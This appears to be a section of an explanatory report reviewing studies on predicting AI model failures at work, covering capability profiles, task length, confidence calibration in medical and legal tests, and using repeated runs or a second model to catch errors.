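The rules' predictions differ even more when a model improves. If the next version writes much better, with a margin of 6, but is no better at dates, averaging predicts 92% success. The soft minimum still predicts 42% and the weakest link 27%. For this letter, the weakest link is closest to common sense, since good prose can't make up for a wrong deadline. Averaging might suit a newsletter, where lively writing can compensate for thin research.

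Prunty and colleagues chose their rule, a soft minimum, by testing it on 20 simulated agents. They gave each agent known abilities, generated its answers and checked whether their method could recover the abilities from the answers. The correlation between true and estimated abilities was at least 0.76 for all eight groups. But they used the same rule to generate the answers and to analyse them, so the test shows that the method works if real models follow the rule, and they leave open whether real models do.

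### One profile for six systems

The researchers then profiled three Gemini models and three from OpenAI. The models differed in overall ability but had much the same strengths and weaknesses. All were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning actions, reasoning about actions and objects, and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight).

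Part of the unevenness in this profile may come from the method. On a logarithmic scale, the systems averaged 5.6 for factual knowledge and 0.3 for object permanence. Their accuracy was much closer, at 59% on questions that required factual knowledge and 46% on those that required object permanence. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a demand of 3 on one ability is as hard as a demand of 3 on another, so comparisons between abilities depend on how they wrote the scales. The three weakest abilities were also the ones their method had most trouble separating from others.

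To connect the profiles with jobs, the researchers used questionnaires from 410 employees in six kinds of work, including administration and customer service. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job, then the five most important abilities for each activity, and divided 100 points among those abilities. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of the system's abilities, weighted by these points.

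The ratings measured how important an ability was, not how much of it the work required. Language ability is important for both greeting visitors and drafting a contract, but drafting a contract requires far more of it. A suitability score can therefore rank systems for an activity, but it can't show how likely any of them is to succeed.

The scores also barely distinguished one activity from another. Planning, knowledge, memory and language were important in almost all of them, so Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, with scores between about 4.1 and 4.6. The weakest systems scored as low as 1.7. An office could use these scores to choose a system for a trial, but it would learn little about which tasks to withhold from that system. To find that out, someone would have to rate the demands of real tasks, predict the results and have professionals mark the work.

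### Do longer tasks fail more often?

Task length is much easier to estimate than abilities. In software tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for the same pattern in other work. They turned 6,648 tasks from a US government list of occupations into 12,078 written assignments and gave each assignment to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work rated the answers. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% of answers met that standard.

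When a task was ten times as long, the log-odds of success, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], were 0.27 lower, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. In METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, which would reduce 60% to 34%. For the leading models of mid-2024, Mertens and colleagues' formula gives a success rate of 67% on tasks of about six minutes and 44% on tasks of about five days. A manager who knew only a task's length would therefore have had little idea whether the model would succeed.

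The effect of task length varied between fields. In office and administrative work, a tenfold increase in length lowered success by about 3.5 percentage points. In healthcare and law, length had no clear effect. The healthcare result comes from 5,235 ratings of practitioners' tasks and is precise enough to rule out a slope as steep as the overall average. The legal result comes from only 600 ratings and rules out a slope as steep as METR's, but not one as steep as the overall average. Field predicted success better than length did. Models succeeded on 65% of the healthcare tasks and 50% of the legal tasks, and the legal rate was the lowest of the 22 job families.

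The assignments may have made long tasks easier than they are at work. Each prompt had to contain all the information the model needed, and the researchers asked for answers of no more than 700 words. A real five-day task often involves finding documents, questioning colleagues and keeping several files consistent. Mertens and colleagues note that the word limit may have hurt long tasks more, which would have made the slope steeper, but most answers were well below the limit. Removing the search for information probably had a larger effect, making the slope flatter.

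The standard of success may also explain part of the difference from other tests. A manager might accept a report with a small omission, but the same report would fail under all-pass marking, which is why models did much worse on the legal research questions with long rubrics. For work that must be complete, an office might predict failures better from the number of requirements in a task than from the hours it takes. A study could test this by recording both for the same tasks.

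Mertens and colleagues found nearly the same slope for leading models from 2023 and 2024 as for those from 2025, although the newer models were more successful at every task length. A rule based on task length might therefore last longer than one based on a particular weakness, but it would be less useful in most of these fields.

### How sure the model is

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before starting a task. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

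In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. It was capable of half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at judging which contracts to accept.

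These were all programming tasks. Medical exam questions are a better test for professional use, and recent models' confidence is fairly accurate on them. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions from 20 specialties. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in how closely its confidence matched its accuracy. The gap also varied by specialty, from 4 points in skin disease to 14 in social and preventive medicine, although some of this range is probably due to chance because each specialty had only 100 questions.

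If a model is about equally confident in all its answers, its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong ones, even when the gap between its confidence and accuracy is small. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a test of answers to patients' questions, Grok gave 69% of its answers the maximum confidence of 10, and GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a 9. Confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated, with a correlation of at most 0.12.

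Models may also be overconfident when none of the available answers is right. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct option in 500 medical questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Models varied greatly in how often they chose it, and some kept picking wrong answers with high confidence. The study also tested the intact questions with added warnings that details might be missing, which hardly changed the models' accuracy. Nothing was missing, so ignoring the warnings was reasonable.

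*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested open models on questions about medical images and found more overconfidence on open-ended questions than on those with fixed choices. Most professional work is open-ended, so results from multiple-choice exams may understate how overconfident a model will be when it writes a diagnosis or legal advice.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI was wrong with a confidence of at least 9 in 31.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. The researchers told the models to act as a supreme court judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have encouraged overconfidence.

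Ten of the cases concerned a 2018 reform and related developments. ChatGPT got seven of them right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The three models scored between eight and ten out of ten in each of the two categories on forming a contract. John and colleagues report that Meta AI often applied the law from before the reform. The models in Huang and colleagues' Chinese cases mostly made the opposite mistake, applying new law to old events. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a lawyer who expects models always to favour newer law could miss errors like Meta AI's. It would be safer to check which version applies whenever the law has changed.

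### Disagreement as a warning

A model that reports the same confidence every time may still change its answer when asked the same question again. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tested whether such changes are a sign of error. They gave four models 94 multiple-choice ultrasound cases, 20 times each. The table shows the AUROC for the model's first stated confidence, for the share of runs that gave its most common answer, and for a combined score, which multiplies an answer's share of the runs by its average stated confidence. For example, an answer given in 15 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80% scores 60.

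| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement between runs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, agreement across repeated runs predicted errors clearly better than stated confidence, which was hardly better than guessing. In the earlier example, an office that can check a fifth of its work would catch about 23% of the errors using stated confidence (AUROC 0.53) and about 55% using agreement (AUROC 0.83). For the other models, the differences between methods could be due to chance. A clinic would have to test which method works for its own model, and running every case 20 times to measure agreement would cost about 20 times as much as running it once.

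A consistent model can still be wrong. GPT-4o was about as consistent as Gemini 3 Pro on these cases, but its most common answer was right in 47% of them, compared with 72% for Gemini. Inconsistency is not always a sign of error either, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found models changing sides on legal questions that had also divided judges.

A different model may catch some of the errors that repeated runs miss. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from US court opinions and asked which of five listed holdings, or legal conclusions, a cited case stood for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six chatbot-style models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions, with Gemini 3.8 Flash doing best.

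Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model chose the same one halved its wrong citations. Similar models can share an error, so the choice of second model matters. In one example, all six chatbot-style models picked the same wrong holding, while three of the four decision models correctly chose "none of these".

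A more cautious model can create extra checking work. Jev, the most cautious decision model, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the questions that had no right one, but rejected the right holding in 26% of the others. Gemini rejected the right holding in fewer than 8%. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 citations and 50 of them have no correct holding on the list. At these rates, Jev would accept about 15 of the 50 and Gemini about 19. Jev would also send about 250 good citations for review, compared with fewer than 76 for Gemini. Avoiding four wrong citations would therefore take more than 170 extra checks, which might be worthwhile for a court filing but not for an internal note. The firm could also adjust the probability at which Jev rejects a citation.

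The value of a second model depends on how often both make the same mistake. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no benefit decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of cases, and about 1.2% of the agreed answers will be wrong. If they share half their errors, they will agree on 90% of cases, and about 5.6% of those answers will be wrong. Staff who investigate only disagreements would then have fewer cases to check but would miss more errors.

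If models really do share the capability profile that Prunty and colleagues found, what staff learn about one model's weaknesses may help them with another. But models with the same weaknesses will tend to fail on the same tasks, so a second model would be least useful where the first most needs checking. For a filing deadline, a date calculator may be a better check than another chatbot.
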